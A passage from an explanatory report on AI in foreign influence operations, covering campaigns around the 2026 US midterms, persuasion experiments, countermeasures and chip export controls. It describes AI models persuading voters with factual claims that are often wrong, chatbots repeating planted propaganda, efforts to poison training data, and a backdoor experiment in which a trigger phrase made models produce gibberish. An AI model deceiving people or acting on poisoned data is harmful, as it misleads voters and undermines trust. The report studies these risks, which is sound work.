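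In 2025 Anthropic found a more automated case. A commercial operator was using Anthropic's Claude model to run more than 100 fake social media accounts for several clients, and to decide when each account should like, share or comment on a post. Also in 2025, researchers at Vanderbilt University published internal documents from GoLaxy, a Chinese company. The documents describe profiles of at least 117 members of the US Congress and a system for generating tailored propaganda through realistic online personas. GoLaxy denied the allegations. The documents are evidence of what the company wanted to sell, but they don't show that it ran a campaign against Americans.

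Microsoft counted more than 200 cases of foreign adversaries using AI to create fake content in July 2025, more than twice as many as a year earlier. Better detection could account for some of the increase. Technology companies also see only what happens on their own services. OpenAI notes that Chinese operators' strategy emphasises running open-weight models on their own machines, which no American company can monitor. Its reports may therefore overrepresent operators careless enough to use ChatGPT.

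### Reaching an audience

OpenAI rates the reach of operations on the Breakout Scale, which runs from one to six. A Category One operation stays on one platform and doesn't spread beyond its own accounts, while a Category Six operation provokes a policy response or a call to violence. OpenAI put the second group of Chinese accounts, which criticised American tariffs and technology policy, in Category One and the Burke Institute at the low end of Category Three. The institute's social media posts got few views, but Telegram channels linked to the same operators generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each.

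Some Russian operations reached many more people during the US midterm elections of November 2026. On 20 October a new account on X posted two videos that falsely accused James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Texas, of sexual assault. Researchers attributed them to Storm-1516, a Russian group that often films actors and uses AI to swap their faces. NPR's *Russia steps up election influence efforts in final stretch of midterms* (2026) reports that 15 bot accounts shared the post at once. About 12 hours later, three accounts with large followings posted one of the videos themselves, and it had roughly 857,000 views within a day. AI helped to make the video, but most of the views probably came from those three accounts' followers.

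View counts can also be fake. Another Russian network, Matryoshka, posted AI-generated videos of celebrities telling Americans not to vote for Democrats, and the views didn't follow the pattern of a real audience. Meduza's *For weeks, deepfake celebrities have been telling Americans not to vote* (2026) cites a Bloomberg investigation which found that the clips could gain up to 200,000 views in the first hour and then none, with hardly any likes or reposts.

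A better measure is how much people talk about a story. In *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work* (Jackson and Hendrix, 2026), Patrick Warren and Darren Linvill of Clemson University describe tracking 11 false Storm-1516 stories about extravagant purchases by Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, or his wife. Each story contained a word that people had almost never used in connection with him, such as "Cartier" or "yacht", so the researchers could count posts on X that mentioned both him and that word. On average, a story made up about 8% of all posts about Zelenskyy in the week after it appeared.

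That is a large share for an invented story, but the count includes posts that mocked or debunked it and any from the operation's own accounts. The researchers also chose well-documented stories, which were probably more successful than most. The study doesn't isolate what AI contributed, and the group's main method, paying influencers to repeat a story, would work without AI.

Romania's 2024 presidential election is the most serious recent case. Călin Georgescu, a little-known nationalist, won the first round in November with about 23% of the vote. Declassified intelligence documents described payments to influencers who promoted him and some 25,000 TikTok accounts that had become very active shortly before the vote. The Constitutional Court annulled the result on 6 December. The documents describe almost no role for generative AI and don't estimate how many votes the accounts changed. Romanian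 journalists later reported that a rival party had paid for one of the influencer campaigns that helped Georgescu, so part of what looked like foreign interference may have been a domestic campaign that backfired.

### Changing minds

The strongest evidence that AI can persuade comes from two sets of experiments published in December 2025. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational Artificial Intelligence* (*Science*), Hackenburg and colleagues had nearly 77,000 British adults discuss political issues with 19 language models and rate their agreement with a statement on a 100-point scale before and after. A conversation was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message written by the same model. They estimated that the most persuasive combination of training and instructions would move people by about 16 points on average. After a month, 36% to 42% of the conversations'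 effect remained.

The models were most persuasive when they filled their answers with factual claims, but the methods that made them more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. In the most persuasive setup, about 30% of the claims that researchers could check were wrong. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than one point on average, which suggests that GoLaxy's profiles would add little persuasive power. Extra training also made a small open-weight model about as persuasive as GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's leading models. A foreign government could therefore reach this level of persuasiveness without advanced chips or access to an American company's service.

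In *Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues* (*Nature*), Hause Lin and colleagues tested conversations with AI models about real candidates. The table gives the average shift towards the candidate the model promoted among people who had leaned towards the opponent.

| Election | Participants | Movement on a 100-point scale |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 2024, model arguing for Harris | 2,306 across both US groups | 3.9 |
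| United States, 2024, model arguing for Trump | As above | 1.5 |
| Canada, 2025 | 1,530 | About 10 |
| Poland, 2025 | 2,118 | About 10 |

The pro-Harris effect is roughly four times that of typical television advertisements in the 2016 and 2020 campaigns. Opinions of Donald Trump were probably harder to move because American voters had been arguing about him for nearly a decade.

These paid participants read the model's messages and replied over several rounds. Someone scrolling through a feed gives a post a second or two, sees other posts that contradict it, and can leave at any time. The experiments therefore show what a model can do once it has a person's attention, which most influence operations fail to get. They also measured opinions in a survey, and a person who moves four points towards a candidate may still vote for the other one.

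Linvill told NPR that it is "hard to persuade anybody of anything" and that Russian operators try to reinforce beliefs people already hold. Lisa Kaplan, who founded the research company Alethea, thinks the operators' final posts before an election aim to affect turnout by stirring up anger or fear. The experiments did not test either strategy.

### Effects on elections

No published study has shown that AI-generated foreign propaganda changed the result of an election. After the 2024 elections, the Alan Turing Institute found almost no evidence that AI had affected European results, according to VICE's *Did AI Deepfakes Change the 2024 US Election*. Judgements of the 2026 midterms were similar. Open Measures' *After the Vote* reports that Russian operators mainly attacked Democrats, yet Democratic candidates did better than the polls had predicted and won both chambers of Congress. Experts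 quoted in CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway* (2026) thought the damage might instead be deeper divisions and lower trust.

The midterm result rules out a decisive Russian success across the country, but the Democrats might have won by slightly more without the videos. Effects that small are very hard to detect. If propaganda moved 0.5% of the people who saw it from one party to the other, researchers would need to randomly assign more than 150,000 people to see it and as many not to in order to detect the shift reliably. Nobody has run such an experiment during an election, and few governments would allow one. But a shift of half a point can matter, since Trump won Michigan in 2016 by about 0.2 points.

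The best study of an actual campaign examines one that predates generative AI. Eady and colleagues (2023, *Nature Communications*) matched survey answers from about 1,500 Americans with the Russian posts that had appeared in their Twitter feeds in 2016. Only 1% of the users accounted for 70% of the exposure, and the study found no meaningful link between exposure and changes in attitudes or voting. These results make a large effect unlikely, but the sample is far too small to rule out an effect of half a percentage point. Confident claims about whether interference has ever swung an election, in either direction, go beyond what anyone has measured.

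Linvill argues that operators can also influence policymakers, by making them think the public cares about a story. Members of Congress shared the false report that Zelenskyy had bought yachts, and Meduza's *Russian disinformation network Storm-1516 is flooding the West with fake stories* (2026) reports that JD Vance repeated one of the group's false stories. One legislator who votes against aid to Ukraine because of such a story could matter more than thousands of voters. This influence would be just as hard to prove as influence on voters, because a politician who repeats a story may have opposed the aid already.

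### Propaganda aimed at chatbots

Some propaganda seems to be meant for AI systems. The Pravda network is a group of pro-Kremlin websites that republish Russian propaganda in many languages. The network publishes millions of articles but has few readers. Its sites averaged 31,000 visits a month in November 2023, according to the encyclopedia article *Pravda network*. Researchers suspect that the network's operators want AI developers to collect the articles as training data, or want chatbots to find them in web searches.

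DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) looked for the Pravda network in Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages that many developers use for training. The archive held 37 pages from the English-language Pravda site in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. Each monthly release of Common Crawl contains roughly two billion pages, so even if all 40,000 were in one release, they would make up 0.002% of it. They could still matter on a narrow subject that few others write about.

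A model doesn't necessarily learn everything in the archive. DFRLab tested this by giving Meta's Llama 3.1, an older open-weight model, the first sentence of an article and checking whether it could continue the text. It reproduced a 2023 article by the Russian state broadcaster RT about supposed American biological laboratories in Ukraine almost word for word. But it could not reproduce anything from another Russian site with nearly 10,000 archived pages, which Meta may have filtered out. Llama 3.1's training data ended before most of the Pravda articles existed, so the test can't show whether models have learned that network's material.

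DFRLab also cites an experiment by Anthropic and British researchers in which 250 malicious training documents were enough to make models of several sizes produce gibberish when a prompt contained a particular phrase. Changing a model's output about Ukraine is a different task, because the propaganda has to compete with all the other material on the subject in the training data.

Studies disagree about how often chatbots repeat such material. In early 2025 the monitoring company NewsGuard asked ten chatbots about 15 false stories that the Pravda network had spread, and the chatbots repeated the falsehoods in 33% of their answers. *LLMs Grooming or Data Voids?* (Alyukov and colleagues, 2025) tested four chatbots and found false claims in 5% of answers and references to Pravda sites in 8%. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a London think tank, found sources tied to the Russian state in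 18% of answers about the war in Ukraine.

Much of the disagreement arises because researchers asked chatbots different questions and counted different things. NewsGuard asked only about known falsehoods, and some of its prompts imitated a user who wanted help spreading them. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue counted openly state-run media, and a chatbot can cite a source without endorsing it. The lower figure is probably closer to what an ordinary user would see. Alyukov and colleagues found that chatbots cited Pravda sites mostly when little else had been published on the subject (a "data void").

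The Talarico video shows how a data void can help an operation that may not have been aimed at chatbots. The morning after the video appeared, Google's Gemini and AI Overview and Microsoft's Copilot repeated the false accusation when NewsGuard asked about it, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*. News organisations had not yet published a reliable account for the chatbots to find. Nobody knows how many voters asked a chatbot about Talarico that day, but those who did were presumably checking the story and would have taken the answer more seriously than a post on X.

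### Is the threat overstated?

People who think AI has added little to foreign influence operations point first to the limits of people's attention. Simon and Altay (2025), in *Don't Panic (Yet)*, argue that there is already far more false material online than anyone wants to read, so producing more of it cheaply changes little. *Why didn’t AI ‘happen’ in 2024’s elections?*, by Who Targets Me, a British group that tracks political advertising, adds that most voters are hard to persuade and that foreign campaigns reach so few people that one can usually ignore them. Exaggerating the threat can also help the operators by convincing voters that foreigners control their elections.

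Others think past campaigns are a poor guide because operators used AI to make more of the same posts. Schroeder and colleagues (2026), in *How Malicious AI Swarms Can Threaten Democracy*, describe groups of AI agents that would keep stable identities, join online communities for months, and adjust what they say to the reactions they get. Such agents could hold the kind of conversations that worked well in the experiments. Drozdiak (2026), in *Russia, China and Iran Harness AI for US Midterm Disinformation*, quotes Senator Mark Warner, who called AI's ability to help operators plan and choose targets "a significant evolution in the threat", but she reports that it was unclear whether foreign operators were yet using it that way against the midterms.

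A rough calculation shows what the two sides disagree about. Suppose AI agents approach a million voters, 1% agree to a real conversation, and 4% of those change their vote, which is a generous reading of the American experiment. The campaign would change 400 votes, or fewer if the conversations took place a month before the election. If 20% agreed to talk, it would change 8,000. AI has removed most of the cost of holding the conversations, so the result depends mainly on how many people will talk politics with a stranger online, which no study has measured for a covert campaign.

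The sceptics' view fits almost everything investigators have found so far, including in the midterms, but it rests on evidence about public posts. The fake accounts that Anthropic discovered in 2025 interacted with tens of thousands of real ones, and the company was somewhat reassured that none of their content went viral. A campaign that relied on private conversations, however, would have no viral content and no view counts for researchers to collect.

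## Which countermeasures against foreign influence work

Governments can act against the people who run an influence operation, block it from reaching an audience, label its material, or prepare the audience for it. *Countering Disinformation Effectively* (Bateman and Jackson, Carnegie Endowment, 2024) reviewed ten kinds of intervention and found none that was at once well studied, very effective and easy to scale. Researchers have since measured the effects of labels, advance warnings and media literacy more precisely. The evidence on sanctions and prosecutions still consists mostly of individual cases.

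### Sanctions, seizures and prosecutions

Sanctions freeze a person's assets and usually bar the person from entering the sanctioning country. An indictment rarely brings a Russian operator to court, but it makes foreign travel risky. US officials can also get a court order to seize web addresses registered through American companies.

In September 2024 the Justice Department used several of these tools at once. It seized 32 domains belonging to Doppelganger, a Russian network that imitates real news sites. It also charged two employees of the Russian state broadcaster RT with secretly sending almost $10 million to Tenet Media, a Tennessee company that paid well-known American commentators for videos. Tenet closed within days, but Doppelganger's operators moved to new domains and continued. Tenet had depended on a US company, bank transfers and American staff, all of which prosecutors could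 act against, while a fake news site can resume at a new address for a few dollars.

Bateman and Jackson found little evidence that sanctions or indictments deter states. Later events have not changed that. In December 2025 the EU sanctioned John Mark Dougan, an American in Moscow whom researchers have linked to Storm-1516. Ten months later the group was spreading false videos about James Talarico. Supporters reply that sanctions are meant to raise costs and scare off contractors, who may want to keep foreign bank accounts. The Carnegie Endowment considers this plausible but found little direct evidence for it.

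Disruption can work for a short time. In 2018 US Cyber Command blocked a Russian troll factory's internet access around the midterm elections, and the trolls complained to their system administrators. A defence official said the aim was to "inject a little friction", which may be worth doing in the last days before a vote.

Bans on foreign media reduce access. When Ukraine banned the Russian social network VKontakte in 2017, activity fell even among pro-Russian users, although the ban was easy to get around. The effect on opinions seems weaker. *Censorship in Democracy* (Caesmann et al., 2024) found that after the EU banned RT and Sputnik in 2022, Twitter users who had interacted with the two outlets posted less pro-Russian material, but returned to their earlier level within about two weeks. Russia retaliated by blocking the BBC and other Western services.

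### Foreign-agent and interference laws

A foreign-agent law requires people who do political work for a foreign government to say so publicly. It doesn't restrict what they say, but it lets the audience know who is paying for it. The US has had such a law since 1938. Australia opened a register in 2018. Britain opened one in July 2025, with stricter duties for anyone acting for Russia or Iran. Canada passed a similar law in June 2024 but was still setting up its register more than a year later.

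The obvious weakness of registration laws is that covert agents, unlike honest lobbyists, don't register. Supporters usually reply that failure to register is easier to prove than interference, because a prosecutor doesn't have to show that a message was false or changed anyone's mind. But the laws have produced few convictions. Australia also made foreign interference a crime in 2018, and the first conviction came five years later, against a man who had planned to influence a minister through a hospital donation. British prosecutors used ordinary bribery law against Nathan Gill, a former member of the European Parliament who took money to make pro-Russian statements, and a court jailed him for ten and a half years in November 2025.

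The US has moved away from such prosecutions. NPR (2025) reported that in February of that year, Attorney General Pam Bondi limited criminal charges under the foreign-agent law to conduct resembling traditional espionage. Prosecutors might not bring the Tenet case today. This is a loss because the most successful efforts to stop foreign influence at its source have traced money to people inside the target country.

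### Takedowns and public attribution

Social media companies remove networks of fake accounts, and AI companies now close the accounts of operators who use their models. Bateman and Jackson found almost no published research on whether takedowns reduce the networks' influence. Facebook said in 2021 that its removals had pushed operators onto less popular platforms, but outsiders could not check this. A leaked draft review for Twitter found that the company did not keep the information needed to measure the effect.

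An AI company's ban on an influence operation is easy to get around, since the operators can download an open-weight model. But the company sees instructions and drafts that no social media company would, such as the work reports that Chinese operators polished with ChatGPT. Publishing what was in the accounts probably does more good than closing them.

Governments can also tell the public who is behind an operation. In October 2024 a video appeared to show someone destroying ballots marked for Donald Trump in Bucks County, Pennsylvania. Local officials called it fake the same day, and federal agencies attributed it to Russia the next day. US intelligence agencies judged that repeated disclosures before the 2020 election "probably helped counter" foreign campaigns to some degree, partly by making the public more aware of them.

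Responding quickly is very important. Chatbots were repeating the accusation against Talarico by the morning after the video appeared. In a survey by the Institute for Security and Technology, practitioners named speed of response as the most significant gap in defending against AI threats in general.

The main argument against exposing an influence operation is that publicity can give it the audience it failed to find. The Russian network Matryoshka seeks this publicity by sending its own fakes to journalists and fact-checkers and asking them to investigate. The Finnish company CheckFirst and its partners counted more than 800 targeted organisations in 2024.

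Officials can reduce this risk by waiting until a story spreads. A campaign in Category One of the Breakout Scale has not spread beyond its own accounts, so a public warning would mostly advertise it. Once accounts with large followings repeat the story, as they did with Talarico, staying silent no longer helps. Officials then have only hours to act, so they need to agree beforehand on who may speak and what evidence they require.

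### Labels, watermarks and provenance records

A label gives viewers information about a post. A watermark is a hidden pattern in an image, sound or text that software can detect. A provenance record is signed data, attached to a file, that identifies the camera or program that made the file and describes how it was edited.

The EU has gone furthest in requiring marks and labels on AI-generated content. The main transparency duties in Article 50 of the AI Act apply from 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026). The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gave AI companies four more months to add machine-readable marks to the output of older systems. *EU AI Act amendments enter into force*, a briefing by the law firm Steptoe, gives the new deadline as 2 December.

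| Duty | Who must comply | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Tell people they are dealing with an AI system | AI companies | 2 August 2026 |
| Put machine-readable marks in AI output | AI companies, for systems released from 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2026 |
| Put machine-readable marks in AI output | AI companies, for systems already on the market | 2 December 2026 |
| Visibly label deepfakes and AI text on public matters | Organisations and professionals who use AI to make them | 2 August 2026 |

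Text needs no label if a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. Breaches can cost up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation. A voluntary code explains how to comply. The law firm Reed Smith's *Transparency obligations for AI-generated content* reports that EU officials have judged the code adequate for demonstrating compliance, but under the EU regulation such codes do not create a legal presumption of compliance. A company that follows the code therefore has a good defence, though not a guaranteed one.

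The EU requires AI companies to mark the videos their tools generate, so a Russian operator who would ignore a labelling rule still gets a marked video from a commercial tool. However, the operator may be able to remove the mark simply by making a screen recording, or can use an open-weight model that adds no mark. The marks are also useless if platforms ignore them. In October 2025 the Washington Post uploaded an AI-made video with a provenance record to eight platforms, and only YouTube told users that it wasn't real, in a description that few would open.

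An "AI-generated" label may also warn readers about the wrong thing. Gallegos and colleagues (2025) showed about 1,600 Americans AI-written messages on public policy. The messages moved opinions by nearly ten percentage points, and telling readers that an AI had written them made no significant difference. Altay and Gilardi (2024) found that the same label made people trust headlines slightly less, whether true or false.

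Labels that call a claim false work better. Martel and Rand (2024) pooled 21 experiments and found that fact-checkers' warnings cut belief in false headlines by about 28% and willingness to share them by about 25%. The warnings worked even on people who distrusted fact-checkers, though they reduced belief by only about half as much in this group. This fits the earlier Carnegie Endowment finding that large, firmly worded labels work better than cautious ones. However, readers may assume that unlabelled posts have passed a check, according to the review.

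Provenance records may be most useful for proving that footage is authentic. A news agency that signs its pictures can show that nobody has altered them, which matters when a politician dismisses a genuine recording as AI-generated. This use requires only honest users to cooperate.

### Preparing the audience

As of 2024, fact-checking had the best evidence. Porter and Wood (2021) found that it lowered belief in false claims by 0.59 points on a five-point scale in tests in Argentina, Nigeria, South Africa and Britain. Most of the effects were still visible after two weeks. Carey and colleagues (2022) found that the effects of COVID-19 corrections in three countries faded much faster. Bateman and Jackson add that correcting a person's belief often doesn't change their vote. For example, someone can accept that Zelenskyy never bought a yacht and still oppose aid to Ukraine.

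Advance warnings, or prebunking, show people a manipulation technique before they meet it. In a 2022 experiment, Roozenbeek and colleagues ran short videos about such techniques as adverts on YouTube. Viewers who answered a question within a day were about 5% better at recognising the technique. This effect is small, but adverts can reach millions of people cheaply. Maertens and colleagues (2025) tracked more than 11,000 people and found that text and video warnings could work for about a month, while the benefit of games faded sooner. Reminders made the effects last longer. A government would therefore do better to warn people several times in the weeks before an election than once, months earlier.

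Media literacy courses teach people to check sources and recognise unreliable ones. Huang, Jia and Yu (2024) combined 49 experiments with about 81,000 participants. The average trained person was better at telling true stories from false ones than about 78% of untrained people, but less inclined to believe false stories than about 61%. These effects are larger than most researchers expected, though many of the experiments tested people soon after the lesson. Even so, courses take years to reach a population and tend to miss the people who need them most, as the Carnegie review pointed out.

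Critics also suspect that such training makes people doubt everything. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023) reanalysed studies of prebunking games and found that the games mostly made players more sceptical of all news, including true news. A later meta-analysis of 33 experiments by Simchon and colleagues found that people's judgement improved without a general rise in suspicion. Some of that team helped develop prebunking, so an independent replication would be useful.

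AI can also help with corrections. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) had about 2,200 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory discuss it with GPT-4. Their belief fell by about 20% on average, and the drop lasted at least two months. Participants knew they were talking to an AI and had agreed to it, so the study offers little evidence about people who would never start such a conversation. It suggests that the effects of facts supplied in a dialogue can last longer than those of a short warning.

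### American closures and European expansion

In 2025 the US closed or shrank most of its federal bodies working on foreign influence, while the EU decided to build a new one. This looks like a natural experiment, in which events outside researchers' control create rough test and control groups.

The federal government began cutting its work against foreign interference in early 2025. The cybersecurity agency CISA fired or put on leave at least a dozen people who worked against foreign election interference, according to CBS News. Attorney General Pam Bondi then disbanded the FBI's task force on 5 February, and CISA's acting director ordered a review of every position related to election security. The State Department's office on foreign information manipulation also closed, according to *America Exposed* (2025), a report by Issue One, which campaigns for political reform. By August, the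 Office of the Director of National Intelligence had lost more than 500 staff, about 30% of its workforce, according to the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute. It then cut back the Foreign Malign Influence Center, which Just Security's *What Just Happened?* calls the last federal body dedicated to countering foreign influence.

The effects on routine work are visible. The 2026 annual threat assessment omitted foreign threats to elections for the first time in nearly a decade, according to Nextgov's *ODNI assigns two officials to lead intelligence coordination on election threats* (2026). *Officials see gaps in election communications as AI makes foreign influence easier* (DiMolfetta, 2026) cites sources who described weaker federal cooperation with states and industry before the midterms.

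Matishak (2026) describes a classified assessment in which spy agencies found no evidence of successful foreign meddling in the 2024 presidential election, when the American bodies that countered foreign influence were still operating. According to CNA, foreign interference did not seem to sway the 2026 midterms either. Taken at face value, these findings suggest that closing the bodies made no difference to elections.

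Comparing the 2024 and 2026 elections can rule out an obvious disaster, but not much else. Bateman and Jackson note that US intelligence agencies may not assess how foreign operations affect American politics, so "no evidence" of success in 2024 does not mean anyone measured the effect on voters. A midterm also differs from a presidential election, operators had better AI in 2026, and researchers, journalists and companies kept exposing operations after the federal bodies were gone. Counting operations doesn't help, because a country with fewer investigators finds fewer operations. A better measure would be the number of hours between a fake video's first appearance and an official warning, which researchers could still reconstruct for both elections.

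Europe's effort has barely begun. *The European Democracy Shield* (Bentzen, 2026) dates the EU plan of the same name to 12 November 2025. The plan's core, the European Centre for Democratic Resilience, opened on 24 February 2026 as a "voluntary strategic hub" for member states (European Commission, *New European Centre for Democratic Resilience starts its work*, 2026). The centre's first-year priorities include tools for resilient elections and an EU blueprint against information manipulation (Balkan Civil Society Development Network, *European Centre for Democratic Resilience officially launched*).

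The European Commission's *European Centre for Democratic Resilience* lists the centre's activities up to 19 November: two high-level meetings, eight meetings of national contact points, a workshop, two training sessions and a pilot forum for researchers and civil society. All 27 member states take part in the centre. The Brussels Times' *Fight for democratic resilience*, an opinion piece published at the launch, warned of a "talk-shop trap". The activities listed don't show that the centre has avoided it, though coordination among 27 governments has to start with meetings.

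Hungary voted less than two months after the centre opened, too soon for the centre to have had much effect. Sweden voted in September, but it has had its own psychological defence agency since 2022, so a calm campaign there would be weak evidence that the centre works. The EU's diplomatic service was also tracking foreign manipulation long before the Democracy Shield. A fair test would need several elections and a record of which warnings the centre sped up.

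### Who decides what is foreign and deceptive

The Trump administration defended the closures as protecting free speech. Bondi's order disbanded the FBI task force to "end risks of further weaponization". The director of national intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, likened the influence center's work to censorship. A commentary in The Cipher Brief rejects that comparison, pointing out that the center worked with other agencies to issue public updates on foreign material.

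The fear that officials will make mistakes has a basis. In October 2020 the New York Post published emails from a laptop that had belonged to Joe Biden's son Hunter. The FBI had been warning platforms to expect leaks of hacked material, and Twitter blocked links to the story. 51 former intelligence officials wrote that it had the "classic earmarks" of a Russian operation, though they said they had no evidence of this. The laptop was real, and federal prosecutors used it in court in 2024. Twitter had temporarily blocked voters from following its links to true information about a candidate's family shortly before an election.

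A larger mistake could do serious harm. In Romania, the constitutional court cancelled millions of votes over a campaign that a domestic party had partly paid for. Governments can also misuse foreign-agent laws. Georgia's 2024 law requires organisations that get more than 20% of their money from abroad to register as serving a foreign power's interests, which threatens independent media and charities.

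Even a very accurate detector of foreign-run accounts would flag many genuine ones. Suppose foreign operators run 1,000 of a million accounts, and a system classifies 99% of both foreign and genuine accounts correctly. It would catch 990 foreign accounts but also flag 9,990 genuine ones, so about ten in every eleven flagged accounts would be genuine. Investigators therefore need further evidence, such as payments or shared logins, before they act.

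Failing to act can also do harm. A voter deceived by an account posing as American has no way of learning who wrote the post, and a candidate falsely accused of a crime two weeks before an election may never recover the lost support. Closing an office also doesn't stop politicians from making claims about foreign interference. The Council on Foreign Relations reports that in a televised address in July 2026, President Trump warned that US election systems were vulnerable to foreign attack and alleged that China had tried to influence the 2020 election.

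US law is unclear on how far officials may press platforms to remove posts. In 2024 the Supreme Court dismissed the leading case, *Murthy v. Missouri*, because the plaintiffs had not shown that officials caused the harm they claimed. The right to receive foreign propaganda is better established. In 1965 the court struck down a law under which the post office delivered communist material from abroad only to Americans who asked for it.

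The free-speech objection is strong when officials judge whether a claim is true or privately urge a company to delete it. It is much weaker when they publish evidence of who runs an account, because this adds information that others can challenge. The closures reduced officials' capacity to do both. A narrower reform could have banned private pressure on platforms and kept the public warnings.

In Canada, a panel of five senior civil servants decides during national election campaigns whether interference is serious enough to warn the public. This keeps the decision away from ministers seeking re-election. It also encourages caution. The panel issued no warning in 2019 or 2021, although officials knew of some Chinese interference, and a public inquiry later examined those decisions.

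### Why chip controls barely affect influence operations

Export controls on chips do little against foreign influence operations. Russia and Iran are both under tight US technology restrictions, and both ran operations against the US midterms. Influence operators mostly pay influencers, copy articles and write short posts, and a small open-weight model can be as persuasive as a much larger one.

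Even the AI-agent campaigns that researchers fear would need little hardware. If agents held a 3,000-token conversation with each of a million voters, the total would be three billion tokens. A cautious figure for an H100 running a small model for many users at once is 1,000 tokens a second, so 35 chips could do it in a day. The November 2026 rule lets a foreign data centre rent far more chips than that to Chinese companies without crossing the threshold for a licence.

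## Why informed people still disagree

The argument over chip controls is about Chinese AI, and hardly anyone defends them as a tool against influence operations. People who have read the same studies still disagree, some because they want the controls to achieve different things. Others share a goal but expect powerful AI to arrive at different times, or draw different conclusions from thin evidence. Many also work for organisations that gain or lose from the rules.

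### One sale, four aims

In *Do Export Controls Erode the United States’ Lead—Or Protect It?*, his side of a CSIS debate, the finance professor Macchiavelli asks, "What is the goal here?" His own goal is mainly economic. He wants to keep the benefits of trade with China while protecting American intellectual property. The controls do badly by that standard because they cost American companies revenue and, he thinks, reduce American leverage by making China more independent.

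In their reply, Girishankar and Borman accept that the controls reduce sales. They care more about whether American companies stay ahead of Chinese ones and whether the Chinese army advances more slowly. They also cite Russia, which they say has had to build precision missiles with inferior parts and at higher cost since 2022. Macchiavelli could accept the point about missiles and still think the controls on China do more harm than good.

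People who put security first may also disagree about the rules. Suppose Nvidia applies for a licence to sell ByteDance 100,000 H200 chips for ordinary commercial use.

| Main aim | Rules that suit it | The ByteDance sale |
|---|---|---|
| Slow China's army | Checks on users, and limits on compute the army could take over | Acceptable only if the chips stay out of the army's reach |
| Reach very powerful AI first | Limits on all Chinese compute, whether bought, rented or home-made | Harmful, however civilian the buyer |
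| Protect American industry | Sales of chips, with limits on chipmaking machines | Welcome |
| Gain concessions | Controls that Beijing wants lifted and Washington is willing to lift | Useful if Beijing gives something in return |

The aim of the controls also determines what counts as failure. Macchiavelli treats Huawei's 2023 phone, which contained advanced Chinese-made chips, as a sign that the controls are not holding China back. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* argues that the controls are mainly about advanced AI and only secondarily about chips. The phone is weak evidence of whether they are limiting China's advanced AI, because a country can make good phone chips and still have far too few AI processors.

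Washington's aims have shifted quickly. According to Phenomenal World (2025), when the Trump administration asked for comments on its AI strategy in March 2025, no major technology company dared to suggest selling China leading American AI hardware. By that summer the administration was allowing a version of this with sales of Nvidia's H20 chip. Former officials from Trump's first term, who still wanted export controls to protect a military lead, called the decision "a strategic misstep".

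### If superintelligence is far off

Biden's former adviser Jake Sullivan and Tal Feldman wrote in January 2026 that much depends on whether AI progress speeds up towards superintelligence (AI that substantially surpasses people at all cognitive tasks) or levels off for a long time. If superintelligence is achievable, they would tighten the controls "to the limits of enforceability". Brookings' *If superintelligence isn’t imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen* (2026) agrees that much depends on this but reaches the opposite conclusion. It argues that if a delay of a few years won't decide who gets superintelligence first, strict controls mostly hand the world's biggest chip market to Chinese suppliers.

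This conditional argument is reasonable, though a defender of the controls could object that hackers and intelligence agencies can use extra compute long before anyone builds a superintelligence. Brookings also makes a separate factual claim, that AI scaling "seems to have hit a wall", with modest gains on some tests and no dramatic breakthroughs. The conditional argument could be right even if this claim is wrong.

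The claim was already doubtful in February 2026. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index of AI capabilities had grown almost twice as fast over two years as over the two years before, speeding up in April 2024. In a second analysis, it found strong evidence that progress had sped up on three of four measures, apparently because of reasoning models.

Brookings was closer to the truth about pre-training. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's internal figures (Pachocki, *Perplexity and Intelligence*, 2026). They use log-perplexity, also called loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen:

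log-perplexity = −(1/N) × [ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N]

Each p is the probability the model gave to the word or piece of a word that actually came next (Raschka, 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*). Lower scores are better. A model that gave every correct answer a probability of 50% would score 0.69.

By this measure, OpenAI's models barely improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period came from reasoning and from training done after pre-training. Someone who looked only at pre-training could reasonably have concluded that progress had stalled.

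The trend then changed in February 2026, the month the Brookings article came out. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the AI evaluation organisation METR, fitted two straight lines to the data. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until that month and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. The typical probability a model gave to the correct next word rose by about 2% a year at the old rate, compared with about 17% a year at the new one.

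There are good reasons to doubt that this is a sevenfold speed-up in AI. The figures cover one company's models and a small set of its own code, and the researcher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement. In *gw's Shortform*, a pseudonymous post, gw (2026) suggests instead that OpenAI failed to scale up pre-training for two years, fixed the problem, and then released two years of research gains almost at once. Such a catch-up would soon run out. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, adds that loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve problems and write code. METR has also noticed that broader indices of ability did not break from their trends when loss did, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

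None of these doubts is enough to defend the claim that AI progress has plateaued. If gw is right, OpenAI had a fixable problem, and the technique had not reached a limit. gw also guesses that the improved pre-training was behind the model that solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous open questions in mathematics. That solution is hard to reconcile with the claim that there have been no dramatic breakthroughs. But the end of a plateau doesn't show that superintelligence is near, so the conditional argument for looser controls is still open to anyone who has better reasons to expect a long wait.

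### When AI does AI research

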